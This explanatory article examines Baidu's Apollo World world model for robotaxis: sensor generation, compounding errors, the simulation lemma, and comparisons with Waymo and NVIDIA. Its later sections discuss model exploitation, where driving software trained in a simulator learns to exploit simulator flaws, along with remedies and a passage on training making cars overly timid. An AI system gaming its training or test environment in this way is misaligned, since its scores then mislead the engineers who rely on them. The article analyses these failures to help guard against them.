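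An alternative is to generate a 3D scene first and derive both camera and lidar data from it. UniScene, a 2025 model, predicts which cells of a 3D grid are occupied, then uses separate branches to turn the grid into images and lidar points. BEVWorld, a related model that Baidu researchers published in 2024, compresses the sensor data into a single bird's-eye representation and recovers both images and lidar from that. It would be a guess to say that Apollo World is based on BEVWorld, since the field moves quickly and Baidu could have rebuilt its generator from scratch in two years.

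LandV uses a separate network for each sensor and links them. The lidar network is a third as deep as the video network because a range map holds less information. The networks exchange information only between each camera's image and the part of the range map that camera covers, which is identified from calibration data. Training also uses labelled objects to compare how well the camera-to-lidar and lidar-to-camera links focus on the right spot, and adjusts the weaker link to match the stronger.

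To test whether the generated images and lidar data agree, Feng and colleagues estimated the depth of each scene from the images alone and compared it with the lidar distances. Real recordings score only 80.36 per cent on this test, because the depth estimates contain errors. In the table below, the video and lidar errors measure how far the generated data differ statistically from real data, so lower is better. The UniDriveDreamer figures come from Zhao and colleagues and the rest from Feng and colleagues.

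| System | Link between the sensors | Video error (FVD) | Lidar error (MMD) | Agreement, whole scene | Agreement, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniScene | Generated 3D grid | 56.38 | 4.62 | 61.22% | 54.94% |
| UniScene, given the true grid | Correct 3D grid | 74.52 | 3.43 | 64.01% | 61.26% |
| LandV, simplified variant | Shared network | 51.03 | 1.29 | 64.33% | 59.04% |
| LandV | Two linked networks | 30.45 | 0.30 | 75.68% | 70.16% |
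| UniDriveDreamer | Shared network | 11.44 | 0.27 | Not measured | Not measured |

Giving UniScene the true grid raised agreement over the whole scene by less than three points, so a correct 3D scene is evidently not enough to ensure agreement. Feng and colleagues conclude that the separate branches introduce mismatches of their own. But the gain for individual objects, which matter most for driving, was more than twice as large.

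The choice between a shared network and linked ones is harder to settle. UniDriveDreamer reports the lowest errors, but its code wasn't public, so Feng and colleagues couldn't check them or measure agreement. The two groups' figures also don't match where they overlap. Zhao and colleagues list UniScene's lidar error as 1.53, a third of the 4.62 that Feng and colleagues measured, so the difference between 0.27 and 0.30 isn't meaningful. LandV beats its own shared-network variant by a wide margin, but that variant also compressed the lidar data differently and had a different training target. The variant's lidar error is so far above UniDriveDreamer's that it may be a weak example of a shared network.

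Generating camera and lidar data together seems to make the camera images more consistent with one another. Feng and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether pairs of image crops from different cameras and moments showed the same object. It accepted 50 per cent of pairs from a version of LandV without the lidar network and 78 per cent from the full model. More than a fifth of the full model's pairs still failed within a clip of 1.4 seconds, although the vision-language model will have made some mistakes.

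Generated lidar can also lack intensity, the strength of each returning pulse. Real sensors record it, and it helps to pick out lane paint and reflective signs. UniDriveDreamer generates distances but not intensity, so Zhao and colleagues had to set intensity to zero in the real data as well before they could train an object detector on both. That works for an experiment, but a robotaxi whose software normally uses intensity would have to drive in simulation without it, unless Baidu generated it too.

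In these detector experiments, the synthetic data raised accuracy from 65.56 to 68.93 per cent with LandV and from 66.38 to 67.18 per cent with UniDriveDreamer. The data must therefore resemble real streets fairly well. But closed-loop simulation is less tolerant of bad frames than detector training is, because each frame is generated from the one before it.

### The same road in different scenery

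In Apollo World, engineers can change a road's surroundings while keeping the road much the same. 机器之心 lists rainforest, desert, coast, tunnel, snowy forest and a road under the northern lights, and reports that the lighting, weather and sensor signals change with the scenery. Baidu may do this by keeping the layout fixed and changing a description of the scene. LandV works that way. It receives the map and the road users' positions separately from a text caption, and can vary weather and light for both camera and lidar.

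Engineers can run a controlled experiment by changing only the scenery. Suppose the taxi starts braking 30 m from a pedestrian in the ordinary street but 22 m away in the snowy forest. If only the appearance has changed, the later braking must come from how the network processes the images and lidar points. Engineers can seldom isolate that cause on recorded drives, because a snowy day also brings slower traffic and fewer pedestrians. The comparison is valid only until the taxi first drives differently, because the traffic then reacts and the two runs diverge.

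Snow and rain also change how a car moves. From 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 m to brake to a stop on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 49 m on packed snow with a coefficient of 0.2. If the simulator adds snow only to the images and lidar points, the taxi will still brake as if the road were dry, so the simulated friction has to change too. 机器之心 gives longer braking distances in rain as an example of the physical accuracy that Baidu expects of a world model, but this describes a goal, not a measured result.

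Generated scenes are also harder to check in the more exotic settings. Apollo Go has recorded plenty of rain in Chinese cities, so Baidu can compare generated rain with those recordings. It presumably has few or no recordings of desert or rainforest roads, and none under the northern lights, so the generator has to extrapolate. Tests in those settings can find faults in the driving software but can't reliably estimate how often they would occur.

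### A whole trip

A complete robotaxi job is the hardest case for a generator because every frame, from start to finish, has to follow from the previous ones. Yang told 可杨 that engineers can choose any start and end point in the virtual city, and that the taxi then accepts an order, drives to the pickup point, collects the passenger and continues to the drop-off.

A twenty-minute trip at ten frames a second has 12,000 frames. A serious error is one that would change what the taxi does, such as a parked lorry vanishing. If each frame independently has a probability p of introducing such an error, the probability of a trip without any is (1 − p)¹²⁰⁰⁰. For that to be 90 per cent, p can be at most about 0.0000088, or about 9 serious errors per million frames, which is one in about three hours of driving. At 30 frames a second, the limit falls to about 3 per million frames.

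| Serious errors per million frames | 17-frame clip without one | One minute without one | Twenty-minute trip without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.3% | 55% | 0.0006% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 94% | 30% |
| 9 | 99.98% | 99.5% | 90% |

Short clips barely show the difference between these generators. In a hundred clips from each, researchers would probably see one or two failures from the worst generator and none from the other two, yet the worst would almost never generate a whole trip without a failure.

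Errors are not independent, which can make the target easier or harder to meet. A phantom car may stay for fifty frames but counts as one error in this calculation, so a generator could have several hundred bad frames per million and still meet the target if they came in long runs. But the error rate may also rise as a trip goes on. If 0.1 per cent of trips fail in their first minute, 2 per cent would fail within twenty minutes at a constant rate, and about 33 per cent would if the rate grew in proportion to the time elapsed.

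The consequences also depend on the kind of error. Apollo World tracks the positions of its traffic agents separately from the images. If the generator omits a pedestrian, the taxi may hit someone it could not see, and the simulator records a false crash. A pedestrian drawn where there is none causes needless braking. Engineers could catch many such errors by running an object detector on the generated data and comparing its output with the agents' true positions. This check would miss a pedestrian who is in the right place but easier to detect than a real one, and that error would make the taxi look safer than it is.

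### How errors build up

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026), a survey, lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges. Errors compound because the model has to continue from its own output, as the traffic agents do. A slightly blurred kerb in one frame leads to a more blurred one in the next, and after some minutes the edge of the road may be hard to find.

A simple model shows what matters most. Suppose each frame adds a small error ε and also passes on the previous error multiplied by a factor ρ:

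eₜ₊₁ = ρeₜ + ε

With ρ = 0.9, the total levels off at 10ε, however long the trip. With ρ = 1, it reaches 12,000ε after 12,000 frames. With ρ = 1.001, it would exceed 160 million ε, though in practice the picture would have collapsed long before then. After 17 frames, the totals are about 8ε, 17ε and 17ε. The last two are nearly identical, so a benchmark of short clips can't show whether a generator will remain stable for a whole taxi ride.

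Most remedies are meant to bring that factor below 1. Developers can add noise to the past frames during training, so that the network learns to correct flaws in them instead of copying them. In self-forcing, a method from 2025, the network generates a stretch of video from its own output during training, and the penalty applies to the whole stretch. Closed-loop fine-tuning of traffic agents uses the same idea.

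Xiaomi Auto first trains the video generator in its driving world model bidirectionally, so that each frame can draw on later frames as well as earlier ones, and then fine-tunes it to work causally, using only earlier frames. The first stage teaches the network to generate coherent driving sequences, and the second makes it usable when later frames depend on what the car does.

The layout is probably Apollo World's best protection against drift. It stores the positions of cars and pedestrians as numbers, separately from the images, so the generator gets a fresh set at every step and can return a car that has begun to slide across the picture to its proper place. This doesn't protect anything the layout leaves out, which may include road debris, puddles and the lettering on temporary signs. The layout can also be wrong, because the traffic network makes errors.

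Published systems are generating longer sequences. Feng and colleagues cite M⁴World, a shared-network model from July 2026 that, according to its full title, does "minute-long streaming" of camera and lidar data. That is much longer than 1.4 seconds, but only a twentieth of the trip in the calculation above.

### What the generator has to remember

In the notation of Zidan and colleagues, a world model predicts from a state sₜ, which should summarise everything in the past that matters for the future. The simplest summary is the complete history. With UniDriveDreamer's image sizes and compression, each group of four frames becomes about 8,300 tokens, the small blocks of data that the network processes. A 17-frame clip has about 41,000 tokens and a twenty-minute trip about 25 million. If every new frame draws on all earlier ones, each frame takes more computation than the last, and the simulation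 slows down over the trip.

Developers can limit the computation by keeping only the last few seconds of frames, but then the generator loses details from earlier ones. A taxi that circles the block to reach its pickup point might find a different shop on the corner. That hardly matters to the driving, but it matters more if road works have disappeared or a lane that was closed a minute ago is now open. Traffic agents should persist because Apollo World stores their states separately, so a child who walks behind a van remains in the simulation when the images no longer show her.

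Other designs keep more of the past while limiting the computation for each frame. Some compress older frames, while others store the full history and use short summaries to select a fixed number of relevant parts for each new frame. When the car returns to a junction, these systems can retrieve earlier views of it. Xiaomi Auto's system can also reconstruct a street as a set of soft coloured blobs in 3D space, known as Gaussians. These give buildings and lane markings fixed positions, so a generator that used them would need less information from earlier frames.

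Running several virtual taxis at once, as Baidu did in its demonstration, could make consistency harder still. If the taxis share one city, the images and lidar points generated for two taxis meeting at a junction must match, showing the same lorry from opposite sides. If each taxi has its own copy of the city, this problem doesn't arise, but the simulation can't test how the taxis affect one another.

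### The 1/30-second limit

Wang's limit of 1/30 of a second, which Wei's column in DoNews also reports, applies to the car's safety decisions and is not a measured speed of Apollo World. A simulator can stop its clock, take a full second to compute the next frame, and then present it to AI Driver as if only 33 milliseconds had passed, without making the driving any less valid.

A slower simulator still costs more to run, because at a tenth of real time it uses its computers ten times as long per kilometre as it would in real time. The simulator has to keep up with real time when engineers test the car's own computer, because that computer's delays are part of the system's behaviour and it can't be paused while the simulated street catches up.

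To keep up at 30 frames a second, a generator that refines noise in 50 steps would have to finish each step in about 0.7 milliseconds, even if the traffic network and AI Driver took no time. With four steps, it would have about 8 milliseconds for each. Developers therefore train faster versions that imitate the result of many small steps in a few large ones, usually with some loss of detail or variety. Sia reports that Baidu also wants computing time to stay stable as the simulated world becomes more complex. Fixed-size images help because a crowded junction has as many pixels as an empty road, but a memory that kept growing would undo the benefit.

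The interval between frames sets a separate limit, even with the clock stopped. At ten frames a second, a taxi at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between frames, and a child who runs out just after one frame stays invisible for up to a tenth of a second, or three of Wang's 1/30-second decision intervals. Real lidar has a similar gap, since many sensors complete only ten or twenty scans a second, but cameras can run at 30 frames a second or more. To test decisions at Wang's rate, Apollo World would have to generate camera images at least 30 times a second, generate lidar scans at the sensor's own slower rate, and match each scan to the right moment between images.

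## How the driving software learns from the simulation

In "AI trains AI", Apollo World supplies the simulated street, traffic and sensor data, and AI Driver has to drive in this simulation. 网易 compares Apollo World to a coach and AI Driver to a student. 机器之心 describes Apollo World as an examiner too, one that can change the questions at any moment.

According to the launch coverage, Apollo World supplies driving problems, and engineers still decide how hard to make them. The slogan has little to do with AI systems that do AI research, such as language-model agents that write training code and run experiments on new models.

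### From the street to the simulator and back

Wei's column in DoNews has the fullest account of how the fleet and the simulator fit together. Suppose an Apollo Go car stops behind a double-parked van, pulls out to pass it, and forces an oncoming scooter to brake hard. The cycle would then go roughly like this:

1. **Find the event.** Baidu picks high-value scenarios out of the fleet's driving data. It hasn't published its criteria, but hard braking and calls for remote help would be obvious signals.
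2. **Recreate it.** The recording supplies the map, everyone's starting position and speed, and the places they were heading for. From that moment on, Apollo World moves the traffic and generates the sensor data.
3. **Vary it.** Engineers change the traffic, the weather or the behaviour of the scooter rider.
4. **Run the driver.** AI Driver attempts every version. If it makes a mistake, engineers can restart from identical conditions and change one thing at a time, according to 网易.
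5. **Feed the result back.** The outcome goes into the next update of the vehicle software.
6. **Redeploy.** The new version goes through road testing and then into the taxis, which meet new problems.

Running the software version that made the mistake is a useful check at the second step. If that version now passes the van without trouble, the recreation is probably missing whatever caused the mistake, perhaps glare or a rider looking at a phone.

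Wei writes that one real experience can become hundreds or thousands of virtual tests. This is plausible, since combining five scooter speeds, five starting distances, three traffic densities, three levels of aggression and four kinds of weather gives 900 tests. At ten seconds each, they add up to two and a half hours of driving, or about 63 km at 25 km/h. Apollo World's claimed capacity of 100,000 km a day would cover about 1,600 such events. Computing capacity is therefore unlikely to limit this step. Finding 1,600 events a day that are worth simulating, and deciding what to do about the failures, looks harder.

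### Testing, or training as well

Public descriptions are vaguest about the fifth step. Sia reports that results go back into "vehicle-side development and iteration". That could mean that an engineer reads a list of failures, or that an algorithm adjusts AI Driver's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does.

The other reports don't settle it. Reuters mentions training, while the Chinese reports mostly mention testing and validation. 网易 says in one sentence that the current use is testing and validation, and that more "training and validation" is moving to the cloud. 机器之心 writes that the car adjusts its next strategy according to feedback from the environment. This may describe learning, but it would be equally true of software that has finished training and brakes because the car ahead has braked.

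Baidu has not disclosed whether it updates AI Driver's weights by reinforcement learning inside Apollo World. It does use reinforcement learning on the simulated traffic, so it has the expertise. Pony.ai, a competing robotaxi company, is more explicit. Its blog post *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026) calls PonyWorld 2.0 a "complete reinforcement learning system" that the company has been building since 2020, and in which the driving AI repeatedly practises difficult interactions.

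Baidu's disclosures suggest that AI Driver learns by imitating people. 站长之家's *百度首次发布物理AI世界模型Apollo World，萝卜快跑近百辆无人车搭载新架构运营* (2026), a summary of the event from the news service AIbase, reports that the new network learns directly from driving data and predicts steering, throttle and brake signals. Baidu also has to screen the human recordings so that the network doesn't pick up bad habits. Apollo World could improve a driver trained this way in several ways, some of which need a much more accurate simulator than others.

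### Finding failures and making examples

The least demanding use of the simulator is finding failures. Engineers run AI Driver in it, collect the mistakes, and fix the causes however they choose, for instance by adding more real recordings of scooters to the training data. The simulator affects the software's weights only through these fixes. If it produces a failure that would never happen on a street, an engineer wastes time investigating it. Missing a real failure is worse, but the road tests that follow may still catch it.

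Apollo World could also produce training examples. Each consists of generated camera and lidar data o, together with the correct action a*. Training then adjusts the weights θ to make the correct actions more probable, by minimising

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a*ₜ | oₜ)

where π_θ(a | o) is the probability that AI Driver chooses action a on receiving o. Someone or something has to supply the correct actions. A conventional planner can do it, because inside the simulator it can read the exact position of every scooter, including those that the cameras can't see. Another method is to let AI Driver attempt a scene many times and keep only the good attempts.

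Such examples are valuable because they can show how to recover from a mistake. A driver that only imitates recordings can drift off course, just as the simulated traffic can. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). If an imitator errs with probability ε per step in familiar situations, its expected number of errors over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². Training it on corrections for situations it got itself into can reduce this to about εT, provided it can recover from its errors. At one error per thousand steps, a driver making ten decisions a second for ten seconds could average up to ten bad decisions without this training and about 0.1 with it.

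### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the correct action. AI Driver would try things, and a formula would score what happened. The aim is to find the weights that maximise the expected total score

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The average is over many rollouts, each a continuous run of the simulation from a starting state. AI Driver chooses the actions and Apollo World determines what follows from them, so J depends on both.

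In the earlier example of the double-parked van, the taxi has stopped behind the van, and an oncoming scooter is 60 m away, travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h). Passing the van takes about five seconds and 20 m of road. The scooter covers 40 m in that time, so the two would meet just as the taxi returns to its lane, unless the rider slows down. Waiting for the scooter adds eight seconds. An invented but reasonable reward gives 5 points for getting past the van and subtracts 0.1 for every second and 100 for a collision. γ makes little difference over such a short episode, so it can be left out.

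Pulling out at once earns 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 points if the rider slows down. Waiting earns 5 − 1.3 = 3.7. Suppose AI Driver currently pulls out in 300 of 1,000 rollouts, and the simulated rider always yields. The average score is then 3.94. The training program compares each rollout with this average, so pulling out has an advantage of +0.56 and waiting one of −0.24. It changes the weights in proportion to

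advantage × ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | oₜ)

which raises the probability of the actions in the better rollouts and lowers it for the others. After enough rounds, AI Driver nearly always pulls out.

If the rider fails to slow down in time with probability p, pulling out earns 4.5 − 105p points on average, because a collision incurs the 100-point penalty and forfeits the 5 points for getting past the van. Pulling out is the better choice only when p is below 0.0076, or about 1 in 130.

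| | Rider fails to slow down | Average score for pulling out | Score for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the simulator | 0.1% | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| On the street | 2% | 2.4 | 3.7 |

With these made-up rates, the simulated riders' failure rate is off by less than two percentage points, yet training still teaches the taxi to do the wrong thing. The error would be hard to find in the training data. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the 300 rollouts in which the taxi pulls out contain 0.3 collisions on average, so most batches have none. Baidu's simulated traffic may well have this kind of bias, since its agents seldom hit the taxi.

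The reward must also favor moving over staying stopped. Without the 5 points for passing the van, a taxi that never moved again would lose only a tenth of a point per second and never risk the 100-point penalty. 站长之家 reports that Baidu wants its cars to stay safe and keep traffic moving, without excessive caution.

Practising mainly on rare dangers also tends to make the car timid. Suppose that crawling past a parked van loses five seconds, which lowers the score by half a point. That is worthwhile if the chance of a child running out is above 0.5 per cent. If a child runs out from behind every tenth van in the practice set, AI Driver should crawl past all of them. On a street where this happens at one van in 100,000, the same habit would frustrate the drivers behind. Developers can mix in plenty of ordinary driving, but the proportion they choose partly determines how timid the car becomes.

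### Published experiments

Other groups have published what Baidu hasn't, though none of their set-ups quite matches Apollo World.

The most similar approach comes from comma.ai, an American company that sells a driver-assistance device. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan, Hotz and colleagues (2025) trained a driving network, without a reward, on camera images that a learned world model generated in response to the network's own steering. The world model also received frames from later in the recorded drive, which showed where the human driver ended up. It used these to compute a path back to sensible driving from wherever the network had strayed, and the network was trained to match that path. The company then put the trained network into its product, which customers use on real roads.

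This is good evidence that driving software can learn usable skills from generated images. But the product's customers have to watch the road and take over when necessary, a backup that a robotaxi lacks, and the product mostly keeps a car in its lane at a suitable speed. The world model was also tied to recorded drives, whereas Baidu says its taxis can set off from any point to any other.

Gao, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, used reinforcement learning to train an end-to-end driver. They let it practise in real streets rebuilt from recordings, rather than in images generated by a world model. The rebuilt streets were 3D scenes made of Gaussians, the soft coloured blobs that Xiaomi Auto's system also uses. In reconstructed streets it had never driven in, the driver collided about a third as often as drivers trained only to imitate people. It did best when training mixed four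 parts reinforcement learning with one part imitation. The surrounding traffic followed its recorded paths, so the driver could learn to avoid others but not to negotiate with them. Apollo World's agents react to the driver, so it could also learn to negotiate, if they react as people do.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a fast simulator built by Apple researchers. Copies of the same software driver control every car, with different settings for things like the car's size and how much risk it takes. The driver receives positions, speeds and a map instead of images. It began with no driving ability and saw no human driving during training. After 1.6 billion km of practice, it beat the best earlier systems on three independent benchmarks, including one with recorded human traffic.

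The group also reported an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the other cars ran the same driving software, which had learned to drive among copies of itself. The benchmark results are much better evidence because other people built those tests.

GIGAFLOW's reinforcement learning used 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, which would take Apollo World about 44 years at 100,000 km a day. A single computer with eight graphics processors ran GIGAFLOW at 42 years of driving per hour, or more than 7 million km if the average speed was 20 km/h. Most of the difference in simulation speed must come from generating images and lidar points, which AI Driver needs and GIGAFLOW doesn't produce. So if Baidu uses reinforcement learning, it almost certainly starts with a driver that has already learned to drive well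 by imitation, and trains it on short, selected episodes.

Researchers have begun to call this stage post-training, a term borrowed from language models. *Towards the Era of Post-Training for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes World Engine, a system from the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and several other institutions. Post-training lowered the collision rate by 45.5 per cent in an industrial closed-loop simulation. The group also drove about 200 km on real roads, and the person on board never had to take over.

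The simulation result is large enough to take seriously, but the road test is too short to add much. A car that needed a takeover every 67 km on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of driving 200 km without one, and a robotaxi has to go several orders of magnitude farther than 67 km between takeovers.

### When the driver learns the simulator's mistakes

The taxi that learns to pull out in front of scooters is an example of model exploitation, in which a trained system scores well by using errors in the simulator instead of driving well. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favors whatever behavior scores highest, and bad driving can be an easy way to score well where the simulator wrongly lets it succeed.

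In *World Models* (2018), which did much to popularise the term, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent can do well in a learned model and fail in the real environment. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a video game by letting it practise only inside a learned model of the game. The score was the number of time steps it survived. When they made the model almost free of randomness, the monsters in it failed to shoot, and the agent scored 2,086 in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent that moved at random (210). With more randomness in the model, the agent scored 918 there and 1,092 in the real game.

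In the 2018 fireball game, the agent that scored best in the model was among the worst in the actual game. Apollo World is very different from that game, and today's models are far better, but the problem still applies. Rising scores in Apollo World can mean that the software is getting better at driving, better at exploiting Apollo World's faults, or both.

AI Driver could also learn to exploit flaws in the generated images. Suppose the generator draws pedestrians slightly more sharply when they are about to step off the kerb, because the recordings of crossing pedestrians were closer and clearer. AI Driver could learn to brake when a pedestrian looks sharp. It would then perform well in simulation but fail to brake for a blurred pedestrian in the rain. The comma.ai team had a similar problem with an older simulator that shifted recorded images sideways to imitate a car that had drifted.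 The shift left visible distortions, which a network could use to infer which way to steer. Goff and colleagues limited how much detail could pass from the image-processing part of the network to the part that chooses a path, to make such shortcuts harder to learn.

### How far simulator errors can spread

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits the damage that an imperfect simulator can do. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the original in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Nan Jiang's *Notes on Tabular Methods*, lecture notes on reinforcement learning, give a convenient form. For any driver π,

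|V_sim(π) − V_real(π)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_P R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the driver's expected total score, in the simulator or in reality, and each step's reward lies between 0 and R_max. ε_R is the largest error in the reward. ε_P is the largest error in the prediction of the next state, measured by adding up the differences in probability over all possible next states. The second term contains a square because a prediction error can occur at every step, and each one can affect all the steps after it.

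At ten steps a second, γ = 0.99 means that the driver looks about ten seconds ahead. If the rewards are exact and range from 0 to 1, the best possible total is 100. If the simulator puts 0.1 per cent of the probability in the wrong place at each step, ε_P is 0.002 and the bound is 9.9 points, or about a tenth of the scale. With γ = 0.999, the driver looks about a hundred seconds ahead and the best possible total rises to 1,000. The bound rises to 999, which covers almost the whole scale and is therefore uninformative.

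The driver with the highest simulated score can be worse on the street than the best available driver by up to twice the bound, because its simulated score may be too high by the full bound and the best driver's too low by as much. In the ten-second case, the gap could be almost 20 points.

These are worst cases, and real simulators usually do much better, because many errors cancel out or don't matter. A building in the wrong colour counts fully towards ε_P but shouldn't change the driving. But the lemma applies only if ε_P holds in every situation the driver can reach. Baidu measured its agents' accuracy on recorded scenes, where the car had behaved mostly as usual. A driver in training tries unusual things, and the simulator has the least data about how people respond to those.

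The lemma is therefore of no use for certifying a robotaxi, because crashes are so rare that even a bound of one per cent would be far larger than the crash rate. It is more helpful as a guide to design, since it favours short episodes over long ones. A ten-second scene that starts from a recorded event should be much safer for training than a twenty-minute taxi ride, even if the ride is a better demonstration.

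### Keeping the training honest

Most remedies are meant to keep the driving software away from situations that the simulator gets wrong. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu, Zhang and Levine, 2019) proposes starting many short rollouts from real recorded states, so errors have little time to build up. Baidu's practice of recreating fleet events would suit this method well.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train several models on the same data and subtract points where the models' predictions are uncertain:

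adjusted reward = r − λu

where u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets how cautious to be. If one model's scooter rider brakes and another's carries on, pulling out becomes less attractive. This works only if the models differ. Several networks trained on the same recordings may all have learned that riders yield, and they would then agree on the same mistake.

Randomness helped in the fireball game. The equivalent in Apollo World would be riders with varied temperaments, including a few who don't brake, and Baidu already has the controls to create them. In the van example, it would be enough if more than 1 in 130 simulated riders didn't brake. Mixing in imitation, as Gao and colleagues did, also gives some protection, because people seldom do the strange things that exploit a simulator. But it limits the driving software in places where people drive badly.

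The most reliable remedy is to run the new driving software on the road, record how people respond to it, and retrain the simulator on that data. Few companies can do this on Baidu's scale. According to 站长之家, Baidu said a world model can't yet fully simulate the real environment and that virtual data must be combined with data from real roads.

The two jobs that 机器之心 gives Apollo World, coach and examiner, conflict. Once AI Driver has practised in Apollo World, its score there is a poor measure of how well it drives. New scenes don't fully solve this, because the same networks control the traffic and generate the images in all of them. Baidu would do better to run the final tests in a separate simulator, with agents trained on different data and ideally by a different team. It hasn't said whether it has one. Until it does, the supervised road tests before each release are the main safeguard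 against software that has only learned to do well in the simulator.

### How many cars run the new software

The last step of the cycle depends on how many taxis carry the end-to-end driver. According to 站长之家, Wang Liang said that about a hundred do. *Baidu stellt Weltmodell Apollo World vor* (Seyfferth, 2026) has the same number in the headline. Both figures may come from the same talk, so they probably count as one source.

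The reported distance makes it plausible. 站长之家 puts the driverless total for the new software at close to a million kilometres, and 东方财富网 at more than a million, so it was presumably around a million in early November. A hundred cars would each have to drive 10,000 km to reach that total, which would take 50 days at an assumed 200 km a day. The cars surely didn't all start on the same day, but a roll-out over the late summer and autumn would fit.

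A million kilometres is about 0.4 per cent of the fleet's 240 million driverless kilometres, and not much more than the 700,000 km of supervised testing behind a single version. The software's share of current driving is larger. The whole fleet averaged about 370,000 km a day in the third quarter, and a hundred cars driving 200 km a day each would account for about 5 per cent of that. 东方财富网 describes Apollo Go as the only service in China that runs Level 4 driving at scale with end-to-end technology, though a hundred cars is a small number to call "at scale".

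These numbers limit how quickly the cycle can repeat. Only the hundred or so cars with the new software, along with Baidu's test vehicles, can show what mistakes the end-to-end driver makes on real streets, including any it may have learned from Apollo World. The other 95 per cent of the fleet's driving can still supply difficult situations, such as double-parked vans and children at the kerb, and show how people behave around a robotaxi, but older software does that driving and makes different mistakes.

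## How Waymo, Tesla and others build driving world models

Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo (2026), announced a driving world model in *The Waymo World Model* in February, nine months before Baidu showed its own. Tesla, the chipmaker NVIDIA, Pony.ai and the British company Wayve had also described such systems before Apollo World's launch.

Developers simulate the movement of other road users in two main ways. One is to have a single video network generate the whole scene, so that simulated cars move the way the network learned from footage of real ones. The other, which Baidu uses, is to have a separate program calculate where everyone goes and a generator draw the result. Baidu's case for being ahead rests mostly on how its simulated traffic behaves, so this difference matters more than image quality.

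### Waymo and Genie 3

Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, another Alphabet company. Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can move around in. When DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025, it said the model ran at 24 frames a second and kept scenes largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute.

Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce camera and lidar data like those from its own cars. Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a fleet's recordings learns from limited experience. Its demonstrations include a tornado, palm trees under snow, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and an elephant.

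The truck is probably the most useful of these examples. The elephant is probably the hardest to check. Videos of elephants are common, but there can't be many lidar scans of one standing in a road, so Waymo has little to compare the generated lidar points with. Baidu has the same problem with its rainforest and northern lights scenes. It hasn't said whether its generator also started from a general video model.

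Waymo's engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- They can change how the car drives, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way.
- They can edit the layout, which covers the roads, the traffic signals, and the positions and behaviour of other road users.
- They can use text to change the weather or the time of day, or to request a whole new scene.

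The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded on the same drive.

Waymo says longer scenes are harder to compute and keep stable, and it made a more efficient version of the model for them. In the sample clips, the car gets through a busy neighbourhood and passes a stopped vehicle on a freeway. Waymo gives no durations, error rates or comparisons with real drives. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that Waymo's driving software trains on rare cases in these simulations, but neither source explains how.

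### NVIDIA's open simulator

NVIDIA has published far more detail. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model that generates camera images but no lidar. NVIDIA released the code and trained weights, so outsiders can test this model.

OmniDreams is a version of Cosmos, NVIDIA's general video model, trained on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. At each step it receives a text description, its own recent frames, and a simple drawing of the street with lane lines and a box for each road user. A separate open-source simulator, AlpaSim, keeps track of the simulated world that the drawing shows. The boxes can follow recorded paths or paths from a traffic model. OmniDreams mostly draws what it receives, so the traffic reacts only if the program moving the boxes makes it react.

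The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, or about half a second of driving. The driving software and the traffic both have to follow a fixed path for that period, which is much too long to test decisions at Wang's 1/30-second interval. Basant and colleagues say they want future models to generate one frame at a time, as Baidu says Apollo World already does.

NVIDIA's speed figures also give the best public indication of how much computing power a simulator like Apollo World might need. One GB300 processor generates 68 frames a second for a single camera but only 12 for four cameras. Four processors raise the four-camera rate to 48, and sixteen raise it to 105. One processor would therefore need about two and a half hours to generate an hour of four-camera driving at 30 frames a second. Baidu's hardware and model surely differ, and its model also has to generate lidar data.

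Part of the speed comes from a short memory. The four-camera version keeps only the first frame of the run and the last 32 frames, which cover just over a second, so a parked van may reappear in a different colour after a bus has hidden it for a few seconds.

The team measured how the images deteriorate over a run of 20 seconds. The video error, on the FVD scale used for the research models earlier, rose like this:

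| Training | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a model that sees short clips | 109.3 | 183.0 | 258.3 | 409.2 |
| Further training with a model that sees longer clips | 95.5 | 151.0 | 202.5 | 268.4 |

The extra training helped a lot, but the error still nearly tripled over the 20 seconds measured. It rose by a similar amount from each window to the next, with no sign of levelling off. Basant and colleagues write that quality remains decent after minutes, but they give no measurements beyond 20 seconds, and a taxi trip can last twenty minutes.

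They also tested whether OmniDreams ranks driving systems correctly. Four systems drove 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec, an NVIDIA simulator that rebuilds recorded streets in 3D. Both simulators ranked the four in the same order by rate of collisions and road departures, which would happen by chance once in 24 tries. But three of the four were the same network with four, two and one cameras switched on, so the order wasn't hard to get right.

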